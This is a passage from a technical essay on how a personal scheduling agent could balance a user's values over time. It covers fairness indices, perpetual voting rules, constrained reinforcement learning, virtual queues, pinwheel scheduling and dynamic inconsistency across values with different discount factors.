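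Here *x*ᵢ is the number of turns that user *i* had in the window. The index is 1 if all users had the same number of turns and 1/*n* if one user had them all. They average the index over all positions of the window, then repeat the calculation for longer windows. If logs A and B repeat forever, their averages are as follows.

| Window | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 evenings | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 6 evenings | 0.63 | 1.00 |
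| 9 evenings | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 12 evenings | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Koksal and colleagues counted a network as fair once the average index passed 0.95, a threshold they chose themselves. In recordings from a wireless network, this took a window of about 950 transmissions with two devices, 250 with three and 450 with four. With a similar figure for an agent's schedule, a user would know how long they have to wait before it looks balanced. Because the index is averaged, a schedule may pass the threshold and still include a few very bad stretches.

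Measured fairness also depends on what counts as a turn. Koksal and colleagues found that network's protocol, CSMA/CA, less fair over short periods than the simpler slotted ALOHA. Shen and colleagues, who measure the time between turns, found the opposite. One likely reason is that Koksal and colleagues count only successful transmissions, which leaves out the time devices lose when they transmit at once and have to try again. Similarly, an agent's log of completed evenings may alternate perfectly between work and friends even if a month of cancellations by friends separates two of the entries.

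### Actions that serve several values

A run with a friend serves both health and friendship. Perpetual voting can represent this, unlike a scheduler that gives each turn to one program. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) considers groups that make a series of decisions, such as five friends who have dinner together every week. If three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, a majority vote would send them to a French restaurant every time, although going there 60% of the time seems fairer.

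In each round, every voter approves one or more options. Many of the rules give each voter a weight that depends on earlier rounds, and choose the option whose supporters have the most total weight. If the voters are a user's values, each value counts as approving every action that serves it.

Suppose the choice each evening is between working (W) and a run with a friend (R), and that ties go to work. Four of Lackner's rules give these results:

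| Rule | How the weights work | First six evenings | Work, health and friends after twelve | Sum / minimum / product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Always equal | RRRRRR | (0, 12, 12) | 24 / 0 / 0 |
| Perpetual PAV | 1 divided by (1 + past wins) | RWRRWR | (4, 8, 8) | 20 / 4 / 256 |
| Perpetual Consensus | Everyone gains 1 per round, and the winners together pay *n* | RWRRWR | (4, 8, 8) | 20 / 4 / 256 |
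| Perpetual Reset | Up by 1 after a loss, back to 1 after a win | RWRWRW | (6, 6, 6) | 18 / 6 / 216 |

Perpetual Consensus is close to a lag rule. Its weights always add up to *n*, and in this example they return to their starting point after three evenings.

Lackner compares the rules on three properties. The first is proportionality, which means that when preferences never change and each voter approves one option, every option wins in proportion to its supporters. The second is that a decision everyone agrees on shouldn't affect later ones. The third is a limit on "dry spells", or rounds in a row in which a voter gets nothing they approve. Perpetual Reset has the clearest limit, 2*n* − 3 rounds for *n* voters, or three evenings for three values, but it lacks the other two properties. Perpetual PAV has no limit, because a value with a hundred past wins has a weight of about 0.01 and may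 have to wait a very long time in a new conflict. Of the eight rules, only Perpetual Consensus has all three properties, though its proven limit on dry spells grows with the square of *n*.

Another rule, Perpetual Quota, did particularly well in 10,000 simulated sequences of 20 decisions by 20 voters. It weights voters by how far their wins fall short of a quota based on how many others share their preferences. Picking voters at random did worse than most of the rules that keep a record, which is further evidence against leaving the balance among a user's values to chance over short periods.

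No rule can give every voter their full quota in all cases. For example, eight voters might face three decisions, each between two options, and each voter might hold a different combination of preferences. Whatever the group decides, one voter loses all three times, even though half the group agreed with that voter each time.

The agent also has to record when it serves a value, not just when it neglects one. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, by Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, reports that Lackner and Maly (2023) showed in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* that no rule can be proportional if its weights depend only on how often each voter has lost.

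Kozachinskiy and colleagues study when a voting rule can ensure that no voter is dissatisfied often. If one friend always wants pizza and another always wants curry, one of them will lose at least half the time under any rule. But if there are few rounds in which a small group of voters has no option in common, a suitable rule can keep each voter's losses to a fraction of rounds that shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. For a personal agent, this is a reason to look for activities that serve several values before refining the order of turns. The researchers also show that always helping the voter who has lost most often can leave someone dissatisfied in half the rounds, even when no two voters conflict more than once. Their example needs as many voters as rounds, so it is of little concern for a user with three values.

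### Where values differ from programs

A processor can measure exactly how long a program has run, but an agent's record of which values it has served may contain errors, and these add up under a lag rule. Suppose friends have a ¼ share of a user's evenings and the agent records every evening planned with them as served, but one in ten falls through. After a year, the recorded lag is still below one evening, as the proofs guarantee, but friends are actually about nine evenings behind.

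When one action serves several values, it is also unclear how much each value is due. In the (4, 8, 8) result above, work received 4 of the twelve evenings. If its one-third share is a share of evenings, its lag is zero. If it is a share of the 20 units of service, work was due 6⅔ units and is 2⅔ behind. The user has to say which they meant, and may never have thought about it.

The hardest question is whether a value should build up credit while there is nothing to do for it. In weighted fair queueing, a sender earns no credit while it has no packets waiting. The Linux kernel documentation describes how to treat the lag of programs that are "asleep", waiting for something, as a matter of ongoing discussion. If a program's lag returned to zero whenever it slept, a program that had used more than its share could clear its debt by sleeping briefly. Linux therefore lets the lag decay, so that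 only a long sleep clears it. Lackner leaves open how to treat voters who abstain, who should not gain an unfair advantage when they return. A voter might abstain on purpose when their favorite option is sure to win, to save their weight for later.

Suppose the user's friends, whose share is ¼ of the evenings, are abroad for 30 evenings. With full credit, they are 7.5 evenings behind when they return. Each evening with them reduces the lag by only ¾, because they also become due another ¼, so the agent would need ten evenings in a row to clear it. That may be more than either the user or the friends want. Without credit, the agent resumes the normal rotation when they return. With decaying credit, it makes up only part of the lag. A fading record has a similar effect for a value that the user adopts late.

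A program with nothing to run loses nothing by waiting, so giving it no credit is reasonable. But a value can lack requests because the user has neglected it. Friends eventually stop inviting a user who keeps declining, and people who have given up exercise rarely schedule gym sessions. An agent that counts only pending requests would then conclude that friendship and exercise are due less and less.

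## Guaranteeing each value a minimum within an episode

A floor is the least service a value must receive within a window, such as three exercise sessions a week. It doesn't depend on how many requests are pending, so it stays at three even if the user hasn't been to the gym for months. Unlike a share, it also stays at three when the user has more free time. Once the agent has met every floor, it can spend the remaining evenings on whatever helps the user most.

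Researchers usually model floors with a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The constrained version has one reward to maximize, r₀, and others that must each reach a threshold. The agent looks for the policy that

maximizes E[total of r₀] subject to E[total of rᵢ] ≥ cᵢ for every *i*.

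In the examples below, r₀ counts evenings of work, r₁ counts exercise sessions, and c₁ is 3 a week. Many papers are instead about keeping a quantity, such as fuel use, below a limit. That is the same problem with the signs reversed, so most of their results apply to minimums too.

### Four strengths of one floor

Because this constraint applies to average totals, an agent can again satisfy it by tossing a coin. If it tosses a coin every Monday and books six sessions for heads and none for tails, it averages three a week but misses the floor in half the weeks. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) warn that average constraints let an agent mix rare catastrophes with frequent excessive caution in this way.

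A designer can ask for more than an average. If *X* is the number of sessions in a week, the floor comes in four strengths:

| The floor holds | Requirement |
|---|---|
| On average | E[*X*] ≥ 3 |
| With high probability | *X* ≥ 3 in, say, 95% of weeks |
| In every episode | *X* ≥ 3 in every week |
| At every moment | The running total meets a deadline at each point in the week, every week |

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the last of these. They point out that a car can't run on expected or future gas, so its fuel use has to stay within budget at every point of the journey. A minimum of three exercise sessions a week can't be met by Monday night, so the designer could set deadlines, such as one session by Wednesday, two by Friday and three by Sunday. McMahan and Zhu's method allows a different limit at each time.

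Four plans show how the requirements differ:

| Plan | On average | In 95% of weeks | Every week | At every moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between six sessions and none | Yes | No | No | No |
| Three sessions in 24 weeks out of 25, none in the other | No | Yes | No | No |
| Friday, Saturday and Sunday | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

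The second plan averages only 2.88 sessions, so a floor that holds with high probability may still fail on average.

An agent often can't guarantee a weekly minimum, because plans fall through. If each session has a 10% chance of being canceled, three planned sessions all take place in only 73% of weeks. Planning five raises the chance of at least three to 99%, but takes up five evenings. An agent that keeps a record can do better by trying every evening from Monday until three sessions have taken place. It then misses the minimum in about one week in 5,700 and uses 3.3 evenings on average.

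### Can one week make up for another?

A minimum "in every episode" can apply to each episode's actual total or to its expected total. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, doesn't violate its constraint in any episode, even while it is still learning. However, the constraint applies to the expected total of the policy used in each episode. The coin toss would pass because its expected total is three every week.

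Many other guarantees for learning agents are weaker still, because they add up violations over all episodes and let a surplus in one cancel a shortfall in another. If an agent schedules six sessions one week and none the next for a year, its net violation is zero, though the user has missed 78 sessions, three in each of the 26 empty weeks. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that a "hard" count, which ignores surpluses, can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when the net count is zero. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) guarantees that the hard count grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many weeks would allow only about twice the total shortfall.

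Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a simulated car to reach goals while keeping a safety cost below 25 per episode. When they constrained the average cost, it came to 19.2, but 29% of episodes exceeded the limit, and the cost in those episodes averaged 48. They then constrained the expected excess over the limit instead of the average. For the exercise floor, the equivalent is the expected number of missing sessions, which is 1.5 a week for the coin toss.

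| Constraint | Reward | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 36.7 | 29% |
| Average cost, with the running total in the state | 36.8 | 33% |
| Expected excess, trained for one limit | 30.1 | 0.7% |
| Expected excess, trained for a range of limits | 33.3 | 9% |

Giving the agent a running total made little difference on its own. Changing what the constraint measured caused the large drop and also reduced the reward by 9% to 18%.

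### Prices that rise while a floor is unmet

The usual way to enforce a floor is to give each constrained value a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. At each step, the agent maximizes

r₀ + λ₁ · (r₁ − c₁) + λ₂ · (r₂ − c₂) + …,

where each *c* is now the floor per step. The price goes up while the value is below its floor and down while it is above, but never below zero.

Suppose an evening of work is worth 1 and an evening of exercise is worth λ, with ties going to work. The weight λ starts at zero, rises by 0.1 for each exercise session the user is short of the minimum, and falls by 0.1 for each session above it. If the agent updates λ once a week, the user works every evening for four weeks while λ climbs to 1.2. In the fifth week the user exercises every evening, and λ drops to 0.8. From then on, the user exercises every evening in three weeks out of every seven and not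 at all in the other four.

If the agent instead updates the weight on exercise every evening, the first session comes after 24 evenings. The schedule then repeats exercise, work, exercise, work, work, exercise, work, so any seven consecutive evenings include three sessions. Both agents reach the same long-run average, but only the second gives the user a normal week. How often the agent updates the weight therefore matters as much as the minimum.

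Two papers describe how the penalty weight on a constraint can get stuck. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) sets a minimum weight, because otherwise the weight shrinks toward zero as long as training runs meet the constraint, which removes the pressure while the agent still needs it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires had the opposite problem, because an excess is never negative and a weight based on it can rise but not fall. They subtract a small tolerance from the excess so that the weight can come down again.

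### Why the prices have to keep moving

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the simpler approach of finding the right weight for each value once and then fixing it can fail even in a tiny problem. An agent moves between two regions, R₁ and R₂, by way of a point R₀. From R₀ it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at R₀.

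Choosing between the two available moves at random solves the problem, with a third of the time in each place. Fixed prices don't lead the agent to this solution:

- If both prices are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ whenever it can and spends half its time there. The regions together get the other half, but they need two thirds.
- If the price of R₁ is above 1 and higher than that of R₂, the agent stays in R₁ forever, and likewise for R₂.
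- If both prices are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the prices give no guidance.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore make the weight on each value part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do in each situation for each combination of weights. Once deployed, it stops learning, but the weights keep rising and falling, so the agent switches between behaviors. None of these behaviors meets all the minimums on its own, so the designer can't stop updating the weights and keep the latest behavior.

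The resulting sequence of actions provably meets every floor in the long run with probability one, assuming that some policy exceeds every floor by a margin. The long-run reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times the step size of the multiplier updates. The guarantee holds over the long run of the user's actual life, but not for any particular week.

The multiplier on a value's floor also records past shortfalls. If it starts at zero and never hits its lower limit, it is proportional to the total shortfall so far, so it is a rescaled lag. The lower limit restricts how much credit the agent can build up by exceeding the floor.

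In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four minimums in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. But these minimums add up to only half the agent's time, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when they take up nearly all of it.

### Virtual queues and the length of the window

Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, analyzes a method that needs no training. The agent keeps a "virtual queue" for each floor, which is a count of the service it still owes. If value *i* has a floor of *c*ᵢ per evening and receives *x*ᵢ(*t*), the count changes according to

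*Q*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = max(*Q*ᵢ(*t*) + *c*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ(*t*), 0).

Each evening, the agent picks the action that maximizes

*V* · r₀ + *Q*₁ · *x*₁ + *Q*₂ · *x*₂ + …,

where *V* is a number that the designer chooses. Dividing by *V* shows that this is the price method again, with a price of *Q*/*V* and a step size of 1/*V*. The nightly example above has a *V* of 10.

The queue limits the shortfall. Since *Q*(*t* + 1) is at least *Q*(*t*) + *c* − *x*(*t*), adding up *t* evenings from an empty queue gives

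*c* − (average service so far) ≤ *Q*(*t*)/*t*.

If the queue stays bounded, the average shortfall shrinks toward zero. Neely shows that the method comes within order 1/*V* of the best possible result, but with an average backlog of order *V* when the floors leave some slack. The averages take time of order *V*² to settle.

For a personal agent, choosing *V* is much like choosing the length of the window. *Energy-Aware Wireless Scheduling with Near Optimal Backlog and Convergence Time Tradeoffs* (2014) gives the simplest case, in which a transmitter sends data only when its backlog times the quality of the link is at least *V*. Similarly, the agent in the exercise example doesn't book a session until the user is more than *V* sessions short. The largest possible loss in the table is calculated on the assumption that the worth of a work evening varies independently from evening to evening.

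| *V* | Evenings before the first session | Largest long-run loss, in evenings of work per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 234 | 0.01 |

If a deadline then doubled the value of work, exercise would stop again for about as long. Raising *V* from 10 to 100 gains at most a tenth of an evening of work a week but lets the agent put off exercise for most of a year, so few users would want it. The backlog also never clears. It hovers around *V* because exercise needs a backlog of about that size to compete with work. A designer can avoid the initial wait by starting the backlog at *V* instead of zero.

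Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, compared the two approaches in a simulated mobile network, where each base station had an energy budget and each user had a limit on how often they could switch stations. Some agents used prices that changed only between training episodes, and others used queues that changed at every step. The queue-based agents needed 10 training episodes, while most of the others needed 70. But in episodes of only 2,000 steps, the queues built up too slowly to prevent early overspending. The queue-based agents left the network with no active base station 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% for the agents with prices learned in advance. Multiplying the energy price by eight reduced that share from 16% to 8% for one queue-based agent.

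Neither approach kept to the budgets by itself. At least 96% of runs exceeded one or more budgets, although there were 23 of them, one for each of the 3 base stations and 20 users. Jeong and colleagues therefore block any action that would exceed a budget. To enforce floors in a similar way, an agent can compare the evenings left in the week with the sessions still owed, and allow only those sessions once the two numbers are equal. This guarantees the floors as long as the required sessions fit into the week and take place.

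They also scored the network in windows of 1,000 steps. One simple strategy used up its energy early and left about 40% of the episode without service. It scored as well as several trained agents over the whole 10,000-step episode, but far worse in the shorter windows.

### Penalties and rankings

Another method is to subtract a penalty whenever an episode breaks its constraint. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the running total to the state and show that the size and form of the penalty determine how strictly the constraint is enforced. With an infinite penalty, the best policy meets the constraint in every episode, if that is possible. Large enough finite penalties guarantee that the constraint holds on average or with a chosen probability.

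The penalty needed to enforce the exercise floor depends on how much the user gains by skipping exercise, which is at most three evenings of work a week. If the penalty is worth *P* evenings for each week the agent misses the floor, and it misses the floor in a fraction *p* of weeks, then *p* · *P* can't exceed 3, because otherwise the agent would do better by always meeting the floor. A penalty worth 60 evenings of work therefore keeps failures to at most 5% of weeks.

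However, a fixed penalty gives the agent no reason to schedule exercise once the week's minimum is out of reach. If the user hasn't exercised by Saturday, for example, the agent could schedule work for the whole weekend without increasing the penalty. A separate penalty for each missing session avoids this. If each penalty equals the value of two evenings, the agent would book exercise on both days.

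Thresholded lexicographic ordering replaces penalties with a ranking. The user ranks the values by importance and gives each one except the last a threshold, above which further gains don't count. The agent compares two plans on the most important value first and looks at the next only if they tie. Suppose the user ranks health first with a threshold of three evenings a week, friends second with a threshold of one, and work last. A week with three evenings for health, one for friends and three for work beats a week split 5, 1 and 1, because the two extra health evenings don't count and the first week has more evenings for work. It also beats a week split 2, 1 and 4, which falls short of the health threshold.

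In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain that the Bellman equation doesn't hold for this ordering, so Q-learning adapted to it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. They propose adjusting the policy directly to improve the most important unmet value, in a direction that does little or no harm to the values ranked above it.

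### When the floors do not fit

If five values each need a separate evening, a four-evening window can't give every value its minimum. Choosing at random which values get an evening doesn't help, because the average number of evenings for each value still can't add up to more than four. The user has to accept a window of at least five evenings, drop one value's minimum, or find activities that serve two values at once.

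Floors with different windows are harder to check. In pinwheel scheduling, each task must take place at least once in every *a* days, and only one task fits in a day. For a schedule to exist, the fractions 1/*a* can't add up to more than 1, but staying below 1 isn't always enough. If a user needs to work at least every second evening and exercise at least every third, they can never spend an evening with friends. They would have to work on the evenings before and after it, which makes three evenings in a row without exercise.

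*Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling* (2026) shows that a schedule always exists if the fractions add up to at most 5/6. Between 5/6 and 1, whether a schedule exists depends on the particular fractions. For example, a schedule exists for periods of 3, 4, 5 and 8 days, whose fractions add up to about 0.91, but shortening any one of these periods by a day makes a schedule impossible.

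*Pinwheel Scheduling with Real Periods* (2025) covers minimums such as three exercise sessions a week, which is a period of 7/3 days. The user must then exercise at least once in any three consecutive days, twice in any five and three times in any seven. *A Simple Computer-Assisted Proof of the 5/6-Bound for Real-Period Pinwheel Scheduling* (2026) shows that the 5/6 limit also holds for such periods. A user who wants to exercise three times a week, see friends once a week and work one evening in every four needs 3/7 + 1/7 + 1/4 of their evenings. That is about 0.82, which is below 5/6, so a suitable schedule exists.

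If the floors can't all be met, the result depends on the method. The table shows the results for five values and a window of four evenings.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Virtual queues or moving prices | The agent rotates through all five values, and each falls about 18 evenings further behind its floor every year |
| Thresholded lexicographic ordering | The four most important values get an evening each, and the fifth gets none |
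| Finite penalty for each missed floor | The agent drops whichever value is least rewarding to serve, probably the same one each time |
| Infinite penalty | Every plan scores minus infinity, so the agent has no basis for choosing |
| McMahan and Zhu's algorithm | It returns "Infeasible" and no plan |
| Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm | It can't start, because it needs a policy already known to meet the constraint |

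Rotation is a sensible response, but the growing queues eventually outweigh *V*, so the agent stops giving any weight to r₀. If the user then drops one of the five values, the other four floors still take up every evening, so their queues never shrink and the agent would have to reset them.

The most useful answer a personal agent can get is probably "infeasible", meaning that the floors can't all be met, because the user can then decide which one to relax. McMahan and Zhu prove that with two or more constraints, even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is hard mainly because the running totals can be any of a huge number of amounts. If the agent tracks only a few values and counts time in whole evenings, there are few possible totals, and it could check whether the floors can be met before the week begins.

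## Why an agent may abandon the balanced plan it made

Even when all the floors fit into the week, the agent may not carry out its plan. It may choose one plan on Monday and prefer another on Tuesday, although it has learned nothing new. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. It can arise simply because the user's values have different discount factors, which may happen if the user cares about exercise over years but about a concert only tonight.

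### Play today, work from tomorrow

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares much less about future play than about play today. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because the benefits of work come later anyway. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

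| Plan | Play | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing once and then working is the best of all possible plans. Today, play is worth more than work (0.5 against 0.3). Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth only 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, and work remains worth more than play on every later day. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays and puts off work again. If it replans every day, it plays forever and gets 1.00, the worst result in the table.

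An agent pursuing only one of the values would have no reason to abandon its plan, because with a single discount factor, the relative worth of two future days stays the same as they approach.

Multiplying the two totals instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem. The best plan is then to play for three days and work from the fourth, which scores 0.875 × 2.187, or about 1.91. An agent that recalculates this every morning without counting the play it has already had always plans three more days of play, so it never starts work and its product is zero.

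### Four axioms that conflict

Pitis proves that no way of combining such values can satisfy four axioms at once. Below, *p* ≻ *q* means the agent prefers plan *p* to plan *q*, and *p* ≈ *q* means it is indifferent between them.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Von Neumann–Morgenstern | The agent ranks uncertain plans consistently, and adding the same chance of a third plan to two others doesn't change their order | If *p* ≻ *q*, then α*p* + (1 − α)*r* ≻ α*q* + (1 − α)*r*, for 0 < α ≤ 1 |
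| 2. Dynamic consistency | Today's ranking of tomorrow's plans is the same as tomorrow's | (*s*, *a* then Π) ≻ (*s*, *a* then Ω) if and only if (*s*′, Π) ≻ (*s*′, Ω) |
| 3. Pareto indifference | If two plans are equally good for every value, the agent is indifferent between them | If *p* ≈ᵢ *q* for every *i*, then *p* ≈ *q* |
| 4. Technical conditions | The method works for any set of values, and every value can affect the result | Every weight *w*ᵢ ≠ 0 |

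In the second row, *s* is the current state, *a* is today's action, *s*′ is the state it leads to, and Π and Ω are two plans for the days after. Other parts of Axiom 1 rule out cycles and sudden jumps in the ranking.

The proof uses two older results. Axioms 1 and 3 imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that a plan's combined worth is a weighted sum of its worth for each value. Axioms 1 and 2 imply a form of the Bellman equation, in which worth today is today's reward plus discounted worth tomorrow.

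Take two plans that start with the same action and differ from tomorrow on. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the amounts by which the first plan is better tomorrow for values 1 and 2. The agent can calculate the first plan's advantage today in two ways. It can discount each value and then add, or add the values and then discount the sum with a combined factor *γ*. Both must give the same answer:

*w*₁*γ*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*γ*₂*D*₂ = *γ* · (*w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂).

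Mixing plans at random can produce two plans that are equally good for value 2 but not for value 1. Then *D*₂ is zero, and the equation reduces to *γ*₁ = *γ*. Two plans that are equally good for value 1 but not for value 2 likewise give *γ*₂ = *γ*. The two discount factors must therefore be equal, but axiom 4 allows them to differ. In the example, *γ* would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

Each way out gives something up:

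| Way out | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Keep the weights fixed and replan every day | Axiom 2 |
| Serve one value and ignore the other | Axiom 4 |
| Use the same discount factor for every value | Axiom 4 |
| Judge each episode by its smallest total | Axiom 3 |
| Let the weights depend on the past | None of the four, but the assumption that preferences depend only on the current state |

The fourth row applies to the earlier choice between alternating, which yields (3, 3), and tossing a coin, which yields (6, 0) or (0, 6). Both options give each value 3 on average, but an agent that judges each episode by its smallest total prefers to alternate. A user who wants balance may therefore lose nothing if the agent gives up axiom 3.

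Using one discount factor is the simplest option for a designer. Pitis leaves open whether an "objective" rate exists that would justify it. If no such rate exists, using one factor would make the agent treat tonight's concert and the long-term benefits of exercise as if the user were equally patient about both.

### Changing the weights every day

Pitis's own solution is the last row of the table. If the weights may change to *w*₁′ and *w*₂′ tomorrow, the same two calculations give

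*w*₁*γ*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*γ*₂*D*₂ = *γ* · (*w*₁′*D*₁ + *w*₂′*D*₂),

which holds for all pairs of plans if

*w*ᵢ′ = *w*ᵢ*γ*ᵢ / *γ*.

So the agent multiplies each value's weight by that value's own discount factor at every step. Dividing by *γ* rescales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect which action is best. With *γ* set to 1, the example works out as follows.

| Day | Weight of play | Weight of work | A day of play | A day of work |
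|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 11 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 0.105 |

The last two columns show what the agent expected on the first day, so the agent now works from the second day on, as planned. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum usually needs no memory of the past, but this one has to store a single extra number per value.

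If the discount factors are constant, though, the weights depend only on how many days have passed, not on what the user did. If the user is ill on the first day and can't play, the agent still chooses work every day after that, so the user never gets the day of play in the plan.

The solution also makes the first day's preferences override all later ones. By day 11, a day of play would have to be worth more than 107, instead of 0.5, for the agent to choose it over work. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and says it is, in a sense, what dynamic consistency means. Giving every day's preferences some weight doesn't help much, because if the days never end and utilities are bounded, the preferences from some finite number of early days still override the rest.

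Another option is to use the fixed daily rule that is best on average over all days. In the example, that rule is to work every day, which scores 3.00. But the agent gives up the first day of play, which would have raised the score to 3.20 without making any later day worse.

### N-step commitment and historical discounting

Pitis proposes two compromises. In N-step commitment, the agent follows its changing weights for *N* days, then resets them and plans again. In the example, it plays on the first day of each period and works on the others. The scores below are from the point of view of the first day.

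| *N* | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Play every day | 1.00 |
| 3 | Play every third day | 2.46 |
| 7 | Play once a week | 2.93 |
| 30 | Play once every 30 days | 3.19 |
| No reset | Play once, ever | 3.20 |

Resetting every 30 days lowers the score by less than half a percent from the best, because anything that far ahead counts for little under the first day's preferences. The agent can therefore take later days' preferences into account with almost no loss by the first day's standard.

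*N* is a kind of window, since each period of *N* days contains one day of play. But it also sets play's share of the days, so doubling *N* halves the amount of play. In log B, by contrast, a user could check balance every three evenings or every twelve without changing how many evenings go to friends. A designer who chose a large *N* only to make the agent stick to its plans would also be choosing very little play.

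The second compromise, historical discounting, lets old preferences fade instead of dropping them all at once. After each step, the new weight is

*η* · (*w*ᵢ*γ*ᵢ / *γ*) + (1 − *η*) · (the user's current weight for value *i*),

where *η* is between 0 and 1. At 1, the first day rules forever, and at 0 the agent replans from scratch every day. The memory factor proposed by Kumar and Yeoh works similarly, but it fades past service rather than past preferences.

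Pitis tests this on a user whose preferences change. Over the first ten days, the user gradually stops caring about play as such and comes to value occasional play. Occasional play is worth 0.5 only if there was no play in the previous nine days, and its discount factor is 0.9. The effective windows in the table are 1/(1 − *η*).

| *η* | Effective window | What the agent does | First day's score |
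|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | 2 days | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | 10 days | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | 20 days | Plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | 50 days | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

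In the rows from 0.90 to 0.98, the long run of work lasts about as long as the effective window. A designer can therefore use the window to estimate how long the agent will keep to an old plan after the user changes their mind. At 0.95, the first day still gets 99% of its best possible score, and the user waits a little over three weeks for the new preference to take effect.

The regular play in this table comes from the new preference, which rewards play only at intervals. Historical discounting doesn't produce a rotation by itself. With the first example's preferences and *γ* at 0.9, the agent plays once and then works forever if *η* is above 0.9, and plays forever if *η* is below 0.6.

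### Constantine and Patience

Economists have found the same effect in groups. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a household of two people who enjoy the same things but discount the future differently. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They choose the option with the higher sum of their utilities.

| Choice | 10 units on the earlier day | 15 units on the later day |
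|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 19.5 |
| Tomorrow or the day after | 10 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 13 | 15 × (0.64 + 0.25) = 13.35 |

Together, Patience and Constantine plan to wait for the larger amount when both dates are in the future, but they take the smaller amount when it is available now. Each would be consistent when choosing alone. Constantine cares so little about distant days that Patience's preferences dominate their plans for the far future, but Constantine's preferences count for more as those days approach. In Pitis's example, work corresponds to Patience and play to Constantine.

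Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of the utilities of people with different discount factors favors the present in this way. More generally, any method that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one person must be time inconsistent. Voting doesn't avoid the problem, because it can lead to cycles in which the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In their laboratory experiments, one participant chose payments for several others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners favored the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. They suggest that a single person may behave inconsistently for the same reason, if that person has competing motives with different time preferences.

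In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal object that the impossibility result conflates time consistency with time invariance. A group is time consistent if the plan that is best today remains best later. It is time invariant if it ranks plans the same way whatever the date on which it chooses. Millner and Heal argue that a group can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance. Pitis's changing weights give up time invariance, because an agent that has been running for ten days treats play very differently from one that starts today. According to Millner and Heal, individuals' choices can't show which property the group should keep. The designer of a personal agent therefore can't settle the question by observing separately how patient the user is about work and about play.

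### The second toss of the coin

An agent may also abandon a plan because the plan relies on chance. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells an example from *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989). A mother has two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She thinks tossing a coin is better than giving the treat to either child outright. Abby wins the toss, but Ben points out that, by his mother's own standard, another toss would be better than giving Abby the treat. His mother refuses and tells him he has already had his chance.

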